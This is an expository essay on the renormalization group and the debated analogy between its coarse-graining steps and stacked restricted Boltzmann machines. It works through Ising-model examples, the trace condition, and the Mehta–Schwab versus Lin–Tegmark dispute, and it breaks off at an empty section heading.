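# The renormalization group as a model of abstraction in deep networks

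## How the renormalization group coarse-grains a system

The renormalization group (RG) is a method in physics for working out how the description of a system changes at larger and larger scales. Physicists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to explain phase transitions such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron, and it is now a standard tool in particle physics and the physics of materials. A deep neural network passes its input through many simple steps, called layers, whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Since the 2010s, some researchers, many of them physicists, have proposed that these networks do something close to renormalization. In this view, each layer drops some detail and keeps what matters at a larger scale, until the last layers represent something as abstract as "this is a cat". How far the proposal is true depends on what RG does at each step.

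RG was developed for systems that cannot be described at a single length scale. When water flows through a pipe, the motion of its atoms averages out, and a few smooth quantities such as pressure and velocity are enough to describe it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) contrasted this with harder problems in which fluctuations of every size matter at once. At water's critical point, under 218 atmospheres, for example, drops of liquid and bubbles of steam mingle at all sizes from the atomic to the visible, and they scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky. Computing such systems directly is infeasible. Wilson estimated that simulating atmospheric turbulence down to the millimetre would take about 10²⁵ grid points. RG instead deals with one length scale at a time, starting from the smallest.

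### The Ising model

Most of the work that compares RG with neural networks uses the Ising model, a stripped-down magnet. It consists of a lattice (a chain, a square grid or some other regular arrangement) with a variable called a spin at each site. A spin takes one of two values, +1 or −1, which stand for an atom's magnetic moment pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins that agree lower the energy:

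H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ, summed over neighbouring pairs.

The number J is a coupling, a parameter that sets the strength of one kind of interaction. Temperature enters through the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each configuration of spins a probability proportional to e^(−H/T). Only the ratio J/T affects the probabilities, so physicists usually absorb the temperature into J, and a large J can then mean either a strong interaction or a low temperature. At J = 1, a pair of neighbours has weight e if they agree and 1/e if they disagree, so agreement is about 7.4 times as likely. The probability of a configuration is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all configurations. This sum is the partition function Z, from which physicists can derive the energy, the heat capacity and the magnetization.

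A general Ising model has many couplings, which may include an external magnetic field that acts on single spins, interactions between spins further apart, and terms that involve three or four spins at once. In RG, a description of the system is the full list of these couplings' values.

### Removing every other spin

McGreevy's lecture notes *The Renormalization Group* (2018) divide an RG step into two operations. Coarse-graining sums over some of the short-distance variables while holding the others fixed. Rescaling then changes the unit of length so that the thinned-out lattice has the same spacing as the original and can be compared with it. The sum gives new values for the couplings, and the next step starts from those values.

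In a one-dimensional chain of spins the sum takes a few lines. Consider three neighbours s₁, s₂ and s₃, and remove the middle one by adding up the Boltzmann weights for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. If s₁ and s₃ agree, the total is e^(2J) + e^(−2J). If they disagree, the two contributions are 1 each, so the total is 2. Now suppose that s₁ and s₃ had interacted directly, with a coupling J′. Agreement would then be e^(2J′) times as likely as disagreement. Matching the two ratios gives e^(2J′) = cosh 2J, which rearranges to

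tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

No other interaction appears, so the surviving spins form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Decimation is the removal of a regular subset of spins in this way. In the lecture notes *The Renormalization Group*, Radzihovsky (2022) keeps every third spin instead, which cubes the hyperbolic tangent of the coupling rather than squaring it.

The table describes a chain that starts at J = 1. The table's last column gives the correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to align. The correlation between two spins r sites apart is (tanh J)^r, so the correlation length is −1/ln(tanh J).

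| Steps taken | J | tanh J | Correlation length, in current lattice spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.762 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.580 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.336 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.113 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.23 |

The physical correlation length stays the same, but its numerical value halves at each step because the unit of length doubles. Two spins eight sites apart in the original chain have a correlation of 0.762⁸, or 0.113. After three steps the same two spins are neighbours, and their correlation is still 0.113. Decimation has removed seven of every eight spins and left the statistics of the remaining ones unchanged.

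A fixed point is a description that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. The chain has two: J = 0, where the spins are independent and random, and J = ∞, where they all agree. Repeated coarse-graining takes every finite starting value toward J = 0. Starting from J = 3, the correlation length falls from about 200 spacings to less than one in eight steps. The chain therefore has no magnetic order at any temperature above absolute zero. McGreevy explains that reversing a stretch of the chain raises the energy only at its two ends, however long the stretch is, so at any non-zero temperature random reversals break up the alignment.

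The name "renormalization group" is a misnomer. Every element of a mathematical group has an inverse, but a coarse-graining step has none, because the value of a sum does not determine its terms.

### Blocks in two dimensions

On a square lattice, the same procedure can be carried out exactly only once. The first step removes alternate spins, like the black squares of a chessboard. Each removed spin had four neighbours, and summing over it couples all four. The new description has couplings between nearest neighbours, between diagonal neighbours and among four spins at once. A second exact step is impossible because the remaining spins can no longer be divided into two sets with interactions only between the sets.

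Leo Kadanoff's block spins offer a more flexible way to coarse-grain. One divides the lattice into blocks, say two by two, and assigns a single new spin to each. The new spin may take the majority value of its block (with some rule for ties), and decimation is the special case in which one chosen spin stands for all the others. McGreevy writes every such rule as a function T(s′; s), the probability of the block spins s′ given the original spins s:

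e^(−H′(s′)) = Σ T(s′; s) e^(−H(s)), summed over all s.

For any given s, the probabilities of the possible block spins must add up to one. This requirement, called the trace condition, guarantees that the coarse description has the same partition function as the fine one. T can otherwise be chosen freely, and different choices lead to different couplings. In two dimensions, the new Hamiltonian H′ generally contains every interaction that the lattice symmetry allows, so practical calculations drop most of them, which introduces an error.

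### Couplings that grow, stay or shrink

Having infinitely many couplings would make RG useless if all of them mattered at large scales. A second worked example shows why most do not. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, a paper that uses physics to explain why networks of modest size succeed, describe an imaginary family of images by a brightness φ at every point r of a plane. Each image has a probability proportional to e^(−H), with

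H = ∫ [ y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + … ] d²r.

The coupling y₀ makes large brightness values rare, y₁ does the same for steep changes between neighbouring points, and y₂ for sharp curvature. Physicists call such a model a Gaussian field, because H is quadratic in φ. Now replace each block of b × b pixels by its average and shrink the picture by the factor b. The couplings become

yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) yᵢ.

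The exponent comes from counting powers of length. In the new units, the area element d²r contributes a factor b², and each gradient ∇ contributes a factor 1/b, because shrinking lengths by b makes slopes b times steeper. The term with yᵢ contains 2i gradients, so its total factor is b² · b^(−2i). With b = 2, each step multiplies y₀ by four, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by four. An ensemble that starts with y₀ = 0.01 and y₁ = y₂ = 1 has y₀ = 10.24, y₁ = 1 and y₂ ≈ 0.001 after five steps.

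A coupling is called relevant if it grows under coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. These labels are defined relative to a fixed point, here the one where only y₁ is nonzero. They do not depend on a coupling's initial size. In this example, y₀ began a hundred times smaller than y₂ and ended ten thousand times larger. After enough blurring, two families of images that differ only in y₂ become impossible to tell apart, while a difference in y₀ becomes easier to see.

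The normalisation needs a check, because the wording in the paper by Lin and his co-authors is ambiguous. They describe an operation that replaces each block by its average "and divides the result by b²". Their formula holds for the plain average, that is, the sum over the block divided by b². Dividing the average by b² once more would multiply every coupling by a further b⁴, and for b = 2 the three factors would be 64, 16 and 4, so that nothing shrank. Radzihovsky's more general formulas confirm the plain reading: in two dimensions, with no extra rescaling of the field, the φ² term grows as b² and the gradient term does not change. (The formula keeps only the change of units. Literal averaging over square blocks also feeds a little of the lower couplings into the higher ones.)

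The size of φ is a convention. David Tong's lecture chapter *The Renormalisation Group* removes the ambiguity by holding the gradient coefficient fixed, and finds the same growth and decay. The ratio of one coupling to another does not depend on the convention. At each doubling of scale, y₀/y₁ quadruples and y₂/y₁ falls to a quarter of its value. This is also why it is a little loose of Lin and colleagues to call both y₀ and y₁ relevant, when by the formula y₁ is marginal.

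### The critical point and universality

The Gaussian field has no interactions in the physicist's sense, since its waves of different lengths are independent of one another. The two-dimensional Ising model has interactions and also a phase transition. The lattice is magnetic at low temperature, where most spins align, but not at high temperature. At the critical point between these two phases, the correlation length is infinite and patches of aligned spins occur at every size. Fixed points are closely connected to critical points because coarse-graining divides the correlation length by the scale factor, so a description that coarse-graining does not change must have a correlation length of zero or infinity.

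McGreevy gives a crude version of the flow that one can follow by hand. It removes alternate spins on the square lattice, as above, and then keeps only the nearest-neighbour coupling J and the diagonal coupling K, to lowest order:

J′ = 2J² + K, K′ = J².

With K = 0 and J = 0.45 at the start, successive steps give J = 0.41, 0.53, 0.73 and 1.34, and the flow continues towards perfect order. With K = 0 and J = 0.35, they give 0.25, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12, and the flow continues towards complete disorder. With K = 0 and J at about 0.392, the flow settles at J = 1/3, K = 1/9, the critical fixed point of these rules. Near this point, a small displacement in one direction grows by a factor of 1.72 per step, while a displacement in another shrinks to 0.39 of its size and changes sign. The growing direction is relevant and corresponds to temperature. The critical value of 0.392 is a poor estimate, as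 expected from discarding so many couplings. The exact value on the square lattice is 0.44.

Much of what happens near the transition does not depend on the value of the critical temperature. In units of J, that temperature is 1.52 on a honeycomb lattice, 2.27 on a square one and 3.64 on a triangular one, rising with the number of neighbours that keep each spin aligned. Yet on all three lattices, the correlation length grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical temperature, and the magnetization vanishes as the 1/8 power of that distance. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls as the inverse 1/4 power of their separation. Lev Landau's earlier theory, which treated all but atomic-scale fluctuations as negligible, predicted a power of 1/2 for the magnetization on any lattice and in any number of dimensions.

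Systems that differ in microscopic detail can share the same large-scale behaviour, which is called universality. RG explains this by showing that many different starting descriptions flow to the same fixed point, because they differ almost entirely along irrelevant directions. To reach the critical point, an experimenter has to adjust only the few relevant directions. The two-dimensional Ising model has two, temperature and magnetic field. Each doubling of scale multiplies a small offset from the critical temperature by 2 and a small magnetic field by about 3.67.

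Both factors follow from scaling dimensions, which measure how fast a quantity's correlations fall with distance. A quantity with scaling dimension Δ has correlations that fall as r^(−2Δ), and its coupling is multiplied by 2^(d−Δ) when the scale doubles in d dimensions. The spin has Δ = 1/8 and the local energy has Δ = 1, both below the plane's dimension of 2, so both couplings are relevant. The same reasoning underlies effective field theories, which are valid down to a stated length scale and absorb all finer physics into a few parameters.

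### Layers, representations and two measures of information

Lin and colleagues define a layer of a standard neural network as an operation that multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The output is that layer's representation of the input, and the next layer takes it as its own input. In networks for images, each number in the first layer typically depends only on a small patch of pixels, for instance three by three. If the second layer combines three-by-three patches of the first, its numbers depend on five-by-five patches of the image, and a third such layer reaches seven by seven. Many of these networks also contain pooling layers, which replace each block of neighbouring values with the largest one and so have the same geometry as a block-spin step.

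Units in the early layers of a trained image network respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers respond to textures, parts of objects and finally whole objects. This successive combination of simple features into abstract ones reminded Mehta and Schwab (2014) of RG. In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, they constructed a formal correspondence between one of Kadanoff's schemes and stacked Boltzmann machines, a type of probabilistic network.

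The physics alone shows gaps in the resemblance. An RG step acts on a whole probability distribution and returns new couplings, whereas a network processes one image at a time and contains no explicit list of couplings for the images it receives. In the Ising model, distance also determines what is discarded. Lin and colleagues object that coarse-graining makes sense only after someone has chosen which quantities to predict. A liquid's temperature is nearly sufficient to predict whether it will burn a finger, and the positions of its 10²³ particles are noise, but the reverse could be true for another question about the same liquid. More recently, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, treat coarse-graining across layers as a familiar idea, but do not take modern networks to be renormalizable in the strict sense of field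 theory.

Testing such claims requires a way to measure what a coarse description has lost, and the literature relies on two quantities from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads nine times in ten is 0.74, and the divergence the other way round is 0.53.

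Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are independent. In the chain at J = 1, neighbouring spins agree 88 per cent of the time and have a mutual information of 0.47 bits, out of a possible 1. Spins eight sites apart have about 0.009 bits. Three rounds of decimation make those distant spins neighbours without changing their mutual information.

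## The mapping from variational renormalization to stacked Boltzmann machines

The physicist Cédric Bény made one of the earliest detailed proposals in *Deep learning and the renormalization group* (2013). Bény treated the depth of a network as the counterpart of length scale in RG, and turned a numerical method from quantum physics, the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), into a learning algorithm. MERA builds the state of a large lattice out of a small one, layer by layer. In Bény's version for ordinary probabilities, each layer is a set of random local rules that doubles the number of sites in every direction. Each layer runs an RG step in reverse and can create correlations only at its own length scale. The probability of any small group of neighbouring pixels then depends on only a few sites in each layer, so a computer can calculate it exactly, without random sampling,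 in a time that grows as the logarithm of the number of pixels. Training fits the finest layer to short-range correlations, coarse-grains the data through that layer, and repeats the process on the result. Bény reported no experiments and noted that the main weakness of the analogy is that physicists' Hamiltonians usually couple only nearby sites, while a local Hamiltonian probably does not generate natural images.

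Most later work starts instead from Mehta and Schwab's 2014 paper, which Carrasquilla (2020), in the review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter*, calls "very influential". Mehta and Schwab claim an exact, one-to-one correspondence, based on a single substitution, between a variational form of RG and deep networks made of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs).

### Kadanoff's variational scheme

Exact RG steps on a two-dimensional lattice produce an unmanageable number of couplings. In 1976 Kadanoff, Houghton and Yalabik published a family of approximate steps, which physicists call variational because they have adjustable parameters.

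Take N spins, written together as v, with a Hamiltonian H(v) that already includes the temperature. Their distribution is P(v) = e^(−H(v))/Z. Now introduce M new spins h, fewer than N, and a function T(v,h) that couples them to the old ones. Mehta and Schwab call T an operator, but it is just a number for each pair of configurations, namely the logarithm of the weight in Kadanoff's block-spin rule. Under the majority rule, for example, e^T is 1 when every new spin agrees with the majority of its block and 0 otherwise. In the variational scheme, T typically consists of pairwise couplings of adjustable strength between old and new spins. Summing over the old spins defines the coarse-grained Hamiltonian H′:

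e^(−H′(h)) = Σ e^(T(v,h) − H(v)), summed over all v.

The free energy of the original system is F = −ln Z, and the coarse system has a free energy F′ that follows from H′ in the same way. As Mehta and Schwab describe the scheme, one looks for the parameters that minimise the difference ΔF = F′ − F. The step is exact if T satisfies the trace condition, which in this notation reads

Σ e^(T(v,h)) = 1, summed over all h, for every v.

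It helps to give the left-hand side a name, τ(v). The trace condition fixes τ at 1 for each of the 2^N configurations of the old spins. Equal free energies require much less. Summing e^(−H′(h)) over h gives Z multiplied by the average of τ over the distribution P, so

ΔF = −ln ⟨τ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for that average. The two free energies agree whenever the values of τ average to one, even if none of them equals one. The trace condition therefore implies ΔF = 0, but the converse is false. Mehta and Schwab's paper printed the two as equivalent, and this slip became the centre of a dispute.

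### Restricted Boltzmann machines and their training

An RBM is a two-layer probabilistic network of visible and hidden units, with connections only between the layers. Every unit takes the value +1 or −1. The visible units hold the data, for instance one unit per pixel of a black-and-white image. The energy of a joint configuration is

E(v,h) = −Σ cᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ,

where cᵢ and bⱼ are biases of single units and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between visible unit i and hidden unit j. (Mehta and Schwab write all three sums with plus signs, which only reverses the sign of every parameter.) The machine gives each joint configuration the probability q(v,h) = e^(−E(v,h))/Zₘ, where Zₘ is its partition function. Summing q(v,h) over h gives the machine's distribution of the visible units, q(v), and summing over v gives that of the hidden units, q(h).

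No two hidden units are connected, so they are independent of one another given the visible units. Hidden unit j is then +1 with probability ½[1 + tanh(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ)], so a computer can sample the whole layer in one pass. The visible units are likewise independent given the hidden units. The machine can therefore represent a correlation between two pixels only through the hidden layer, either through a hidden unit connected to both or through a chain of connections that includes other units.

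Training adjusts the weights to bring q(v) close to the data's distribution P(v) by minimising the KL divergence D(P‖q). Each step changes the weight wᵢⱼ in proportion to the difference between two averages of the product vᵢhⱼ. The first is over the data, with v taken from a training example and h drawn from the formula above. The second is over the machine's own distribution, and it can't be summed directly because 1,600 visible units have more than 10⁴⁸¹ configurations. The usual shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts at a training example, draws the hidden units, then new visible units from those, then the hidden units again, and uses this reconstruction in place of the machine's average. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) note in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* that the shortcut works well in practice but does not follow the gradient of any function. A trained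 RBM therefore only approximately minimises the KL divergence.

To build a deep network, one trains an RBM, passes every training example through it, and records the resulting values of the hidden units. These values become the training data for the next RBM, and so on up the stack.

### One substitution

Both constructions couple visible variables to hidden ones and then sum over one of the two sets. Mehta and Schwab connect them by defining

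T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v).

Kadanoff's formula contains T(v,h) − H(v), which is now simply −E(v,h). The formula becomes

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ e^(−E(v,h)) = Zₘ q(h), summed over all v.

The coarse-grained Hamiltonian is thus −ln q(h), up to a constant, so the renormalized distribution is the same as the distribution of the machine's hidden units. Mehta and Schwab observe that the argument does not depend on the form of E, so it covers every Boltzmann machine, restricted or not.

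For an RBM one can write the hidden Hamiltonian out in full:

H′(h) = −Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ ln[2 cosh(cᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhⱼ)],

where the sum inside the cosine runs over the hidden units and the sum outside it over the visible ones. A visible unit that connects to four hidden units generally couples all four of them, just as the removal of a spin from the square lattice couples its four neighbours. The hidden units therefore interact with one another although no connection joins them directly.

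The derivation does not require the RBM to be trained, so the identity holds for random weights as well as trained ones. H(v) enters through the definition of T and cancels at once, leaving H′ dependent on the data only through the weights. Chung and Kao (2020) also note, in *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group*, that the machine's partition function in this construction equals the renormalized one for any choice of weights. The data affect the mapping only through the trace condition.

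### What "exact" requires

With Mehta and Schwab's T, the sum in the trace condition becomes

τ(v) = (Zₘ/Z) · q(v)/P(v).

This equals 1 at every v only if the machine reproduces the data's distribution exactly and its partition function equals Z. Then the KL divergence is zero, and e^T is exactly the machine's conditional probability q(h|v) of the hidden units given the visible ones. Mehta and Schwab derive both results, which are the reason for regarding RBM training as a way of approaching an exact RG step.

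Chung and Kao point out that the reverse does not quite hold. A KL divergence of zero makes τ the same for every v, but not necessarily equal to one. This does not affect the probabilities, because adding a constant to E leaves them unchanged and can make Zₘ equal to Z.

A larger difference separates the two fields' practice. Since ⟨τ⟩ = Zₘ/Z, the quantity that each field minimises is a function of τ:

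ΔF = −ln ⟨τ⟩ and D(P‖q) = ln ⟨τ⟩ − ⟨ln τ⟩.

The free-energy difference ΔF depends only on the average of τ, while the KL divergence depends only on how unevenly τ is spread over the configurations, so doubling every value of τ does not change the divergence. The trace condition constrains both the average and the spread, since it requires τ to equal one for every configuration. RG calculations that minimise ΔF can therefore leave τ very uneven, while RBM training evens τ out but does not constrain its average.

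Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the two fields use distinct approximations. Chung and Kao think the difference is more fundamental. In Kadanoff's original procedure, they write, T satisfies the trace condition for every value of its parameters, and the physicist uses the parameters to improve a bound on the free energy. In the RBM version, T in general cannot satisfy the trace condition for any choice of weights. Training uses all the parameters to approach the condition, leaving none to improve the bound. Chung and Kao conclude that the mapping is not a proper RG transformation. The word "exact" in Mehta and Schwab's title is accurate for the algebra that connects T to E, but it does not mean that a trained network performs an exact RG step.

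### Two networks for a chain of spins

Mehta and Schwab illustrate the mapping with the one-dimensional Ising chain. Their network leaves every other visible spin unconnected. Each hidden unit connects to two successive spins in the remaining half with weight J, the original coupling, so the connected visible spins and the hidden units alternate along a chain. Summing over these visible spins repeats the decimation calculation and gives the hidden units the weaker coupling J′ of the decimated chain. A further layer with weights J′ performs the next step. The hidden units are in effect new copies of the unconnected spins.

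As Mehta and Schwab acknowledge, this network holds no information about the unconnected half of the spins. At J = 1, an unconnected spin in the data has only 0.31 bits of uncertainty once its two neighbours are known, but the machine assigns it one full bit. The KL divergence is therefore 0.69 bits per unconnected spin, and τ varies between configurations. The network carries out decimation perfectly but still fails the mapping's test of exactness, because T = H − E is not the T that decimation uses.

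A different network fits the data perfectly but does no coarse-graining. The chain is closed into a ring, and the machine has one hidden unit for each pair of neighbouring spins, connected to both with weight w. If cosh 2w = e^(2J), which at J = 1 means w ≈ 1.34, summing over the hidden units returns the data's distribution exactly. The KL divergence is then zero, and adding a constant to E makes τ equal to one everywhere. But the ring of hidden units has as many spins as the data and, because the arrangement is symmetric, the same coupling J. Stacking a hundred such layers would leave the correlation length at 3.67 spacings.

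Kadanoff's scheme excludes this second network by requiring fewer new spins than old ones. However, the derivation of the mapping does not use that requirement, and Mehta and Schwab note that hidden layers larger than their input are common in practice.

### The experiment on the two-dimensional Ising model

To see what a trained network does, Mehta and Schwab generated samples of a 40 × 40 Ising lattice by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws configurations at random with the right probabilities. They used a coupling of J = 0.408, a temperature about 8 per cent above the critical one. They put the critical coupling at 0.4352 rather than the standard 0.4407, but the chosen J is on the disordered side of both. The main text gives 20,000 samples and the appendix 40,000, with no explanation of the difference.

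The network had four layers of 1600, 400, 100 and 25 units, the sizes that three rounds of 2 × 2 blocking would produce. Mehta and Schwab trained the three RBMs in sequence by contrastive divergence, with 200 passes through the data for each. They did not arrange the units on a grid or restrict which visible units a hidden unit could connect to, so the network had no built-in information about which spins were neighbours. But they added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and drives most of them to zero.

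Mehta and Schwab then computed each hidden unit's effective receptive field, its pattern of influence on the original lattice, by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers. In the trained network, each unit depended on a compact patch of spins. The patches were about the same size within a layer and grew from layer to layer, much as Kadanoff's blocks do. The network could reconstruct the large light and dark regions of the original samples from the 25 units of its top layer, a 64-fold compression. Mehta and Schwab show three such reconstructions and describe the agreement as qualitative.

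The emergence of local blocks is the paper's most striking result, but the set-up makes it less surprising. Mehta and Schwab built in sparsity by choosing an L1 penalty strong enough to prevent all-to-all connections between layers, so the only open question was which spins each unit would connect to. A unit with few connections explains most about the data if it connects to strongly correlated spins, which in an Ising lattice are neighbours. The size of the blocks fits this explanation. At J = 0.408 the correlation length is about 7.5 lattice spacings, and dividing the lattice evenly among 25 units gives each an 8 × 8 patch of spins. Any sparse model of locally correlated data would probably find patches of roughly this kind.

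Mehta and Schwab also did not report the measurements that would distinguish RG from other forms of local averaging: couplings for the hidden layers, scaling dimensions and a comparison with block spins computed from the same samples. De Mello Koch and colleagues and *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) later made such comparisons and found both RG-like patterns and quantitative discrepancies.

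### The counterexample and the trace condition

In August 2016, Lin and Tegmark rejected the mapping in the first version of their paper, before Rolnick became a coauthor. Its appendix contained a counterexample, a joint system of visible and hidden variables that has the same partition function as the visible variables alone but gives the visible variables a different distribution. The printed equivalence implied that equal free energies are enough for an exact RG step, so this system would count as an exact step.

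The construction adds an arbitrary function K(v) to the Hamiltonian of the visible variables, divides the resulting weights by their sum, and multiplies them by the weights of an independent set of hidden variables with the original Hamiltonian. These products sum to Z for any K. For example, suppose the two values of a single bit have weights 1 and 1/3, so that Z = 4/3, and let K be ln 3 for the first value and 0 for the second.

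| Value of the bit | Original weight | Original probability | K | New weight | New probability | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3/4 | ln 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 |

Dividing the new weights by their sum, 2/3, turns them into probabilities. Multiplying these by the weights of a hidden bit, 1 and 1/3, and summing restores the original total of 4/3. The partition function is therefore unchanged, but a bit that was three times as likely to take one value as the other now takes each with equal probability.

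Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*. They agreed that matching the free energy is not enough to recover the distribution, and said they had never claimed it was. The free energy is a single number, but physicists usually want its derivatives, such as the magnetization. Kadanoff, Houghton and Yalabik had warned in 1976 that a good approximation to the free energy does not guarantee accurate derivatives. Schwab and Mehta argued that variational RG depends on the trace condition, which the counterexample violates. The "if and only if" in their 2014 paper was a typographical error and should have been a one-way implication.

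The last column of the table confirms the reply, since the values of τ are 2/3 and 2 rather than one. Their average over the original probabilities is ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × 2 = 1, which is why the free energies match. The KL divergence between the original and the new distribution is 0.19 bits, so an RBM trained to convergence on this bit would not settle on the fair coin. The counterexample refutes the equation as printed but does not affect the identity T = H − E. Still, Lin and Tegmark had grounds for their reading beyond one misplaced symbol, because the introduction to the 2014 paper states that minimising the free-energy difference "ensures" that the coarse system preserves long-distance information, a claim that the reply abandons.

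Lin and Tegmark answered in a second version of their paper, in September 2016, with an objection to the trace condition itself. Hidden units that do not interact with the visible ones satisfy it as well. Let P(v) be the distribution of pictures of dogs, let r(h) be any other distribution, for instance that of pictures of cats, and set T(v,h) = ln r(h). For every v, the sum of e^T over h is the sum of r(h), which is one. Kadanoff's formula then gives

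e^(−H′(h)) = Σ r(h) e^(−H(v)) = Z r(h), summed over all v.

The renormalized distribution is r, so by this standard a cat is a renormalized dog.

Such hidden units keep no information about the data, because the joint distribution of v and h is e^(T(v,h) − H(v))/Z = P(v) r(h), which makes the two independent. De Mello Koch and colleagues later made the same point about the mapping's equations. They multiplied the visible and hidden distributions of an arbitrary RG step to get a joint distribution in which the two layers are uncorrelated. This distribution satisfies the equations that Mehta and Schwab use to identify the RBM with RG, although it resembles neither an RBM nor RG. They conclude that Mehta and Schwab's argument shows only that RBM learning is consistent with the structure of RG.

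The cat-and-dog case is less damaging for RBMs than it looks, because an RBM has no connections among its visible units and can represent only independent pixels if its hidden units do not depend on the data. On a long Ising chain at J = 1, the KL divergence of such an RBM would be about 0.47 bits per spin, and training would move it away from that solution. However, Mehta and Schwab's argument also covers Boltzmann machines with connections among their visible units, which can fit the data without using their hidden units. The trace condition therefore guarantees that adding hidden variables does not disturb the visible ones, but not that the hidden variables describe anything.

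### Whether renormalization is supervised learning

The exchange over the trace condition was part of a broader disagreement about what makes a feature worth keeping. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as the label "cat", and the network learns to predict it. RBM training is unsupervised because it uses only the examples, without answers. The second version of Lin and Tegmark's paper describes RG as "a special case of supervised learning" because, they argue, coarse-graining presupposes a choice of what to predict. In physics, the quantities to predict are the system's large-scale properties.

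Mehta and Schwab anticipated part of this in 2014. They wrote that in classification the task determines what is relevant, and they restricted their claim to unsupervised training. That restriction leaves "relevant" without a clear meaning. In RG, a quantity is relevant if it grows under repeated changes of length scale, and RBM training involves no such change. The KL divergence weights every regularity in the data, fine or coarse, by how much it affects the probabilities.

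Calling RG "supervised" is nevertheless a stretch. A physicist who coarse-grains a magnet has no labelled examples. The physicist makes a general choice in advance, to preserve behaviour over long distances, and the calculation then determines which couplings affect that behaviour. Lin and colleagues also allow an exception in a footnote to the final version, where they accept MERA, the method that Bény adapted, as an unsupervised learning problem whose solution produces an RG flow. They attribute this to the special structure of the MERA network and add that a generic adjustable model has no such interpretation. In MERA, the wiring fixes the length scale at which each layer acts. The exception therefore supports a narrower form of their objection, that fitting the data does not by itself define what counts as coarse, though either a label or the architecture can supply the definition.

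The final version of the paper, published in 2017 with Rolnick as third author, omits the counterexample and the exchange over the trace condition. It repeats the claim that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning, but concludes more mildly that RG "can be thought of as" a type of supervised learning in which large-scale properties serve as the features. Lin and colleagues suggest that some other transformation might replace the change of scale in tasks where the desired features are not large-scale. They write that whether to call a procedure renormalization is "ultimately a matter of semantics", and they consider it an open question whether ideas such as fixed points can provide concrete insight into learning algorithms.

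Their own definition of renormalization is stricter than Mehta and Schwab's because it requires the Hamiltonian to keep its functional form after each step, so that only its parameters change and one can follow them as a flow. Mehta and Schwab allow couplings of every order among all the spins. Any distribution that gives every spin configuration a non-zero probability has a Hamiltonian of this form, so requiring the form to stay the same excludes nothing. This generality lets the mapping apply to every RBM, but it also removes most of RG's predictive content, which comes from showing that a few couplings are enough.

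### How much the mapping establishes

The mapping is algebraically correct. For any data distribution and any Boltzmann machine, setting T = H − E turns Kadanoff's formula into the machine's hidden distribution. Because this holds for any weights, it cannot explain what training achieves, and the Ising experiment is the only support for the claim that deep networks "may be employing a generalized RG-like scheme". The mapping also does not extend directly to networks such as image classifiers, which compute each layer as a fixed function of the previous one and so define no joint energy for the two layers.

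Chung and Kao offer a repair. They define e^T as q(h|v), the probability with which the machine draws its hidden units for a given input. These probabilities add up to one for every v, so the trace condition holds for all weights, trained or untrained. The coarse distribution is then the one that results from passing the data through the layer:

p′(h) = Σ q(h|v) P(v), summed over all v.

This is also the distribution on which the next RBM in a stack trains, so the repaired version matches how RBMs are stacked in practice. It agrees with Mehta and Schwab's version when the machine fits the data perfectly. However, every random layer now counts as a valid RG step. Chung and Kao acknowledge that the criterion for choosing the weights is arbitrary from the standpoint of RG. They want a good step to lead quickly to the fixed point and leave few long-range couplings. Whether minimising the KL divergence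 produces such steps is an empirical question.

A trained RBM will probably not always keep the same variables as RG. After a block-spin step, the fine spins still interact with one another when the coarse spins are known, and RG is designed to discard these short-distance correlations. In an RBM the visible units are independent once the hidden ones are known, so a machine that fits the data perfectly must encode every correlation between neighbours in its hidden layer. A hidden layer that is too small for this has to leave some correlations out, and the KL divergence penalises the loss of strong ones most. RG instead keeps the correlations that persist over long distances, however weak they are. The Ising model is a lenient test because the two criteria largely coincide there: the average of a block of spins summarises both the strong agreement between neighbours and the block's influence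 on distant spins. In a system whose strongest local patterns have no influence at a distance, the two criteria would select different variables.

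## What networks trained on magnet models learn

Physicists know how magnets behave under RG, so experiments on magnets can test whether training an RBM produces something like an RG step. The main checks come from the two-dimensional Ising model. RG moves its temperature away from the critical value, T_c ≈ 2.27 in units of J, and its spin and energy have scaling dimensions of 1/8 and 1. Since 2018, several groups have compared trained networks with these facts. Most used RBMs with 100 to 6,400 visible units, which are small networks of a type that practitioners now seldom use.

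### A flow that ends near the critical temperature

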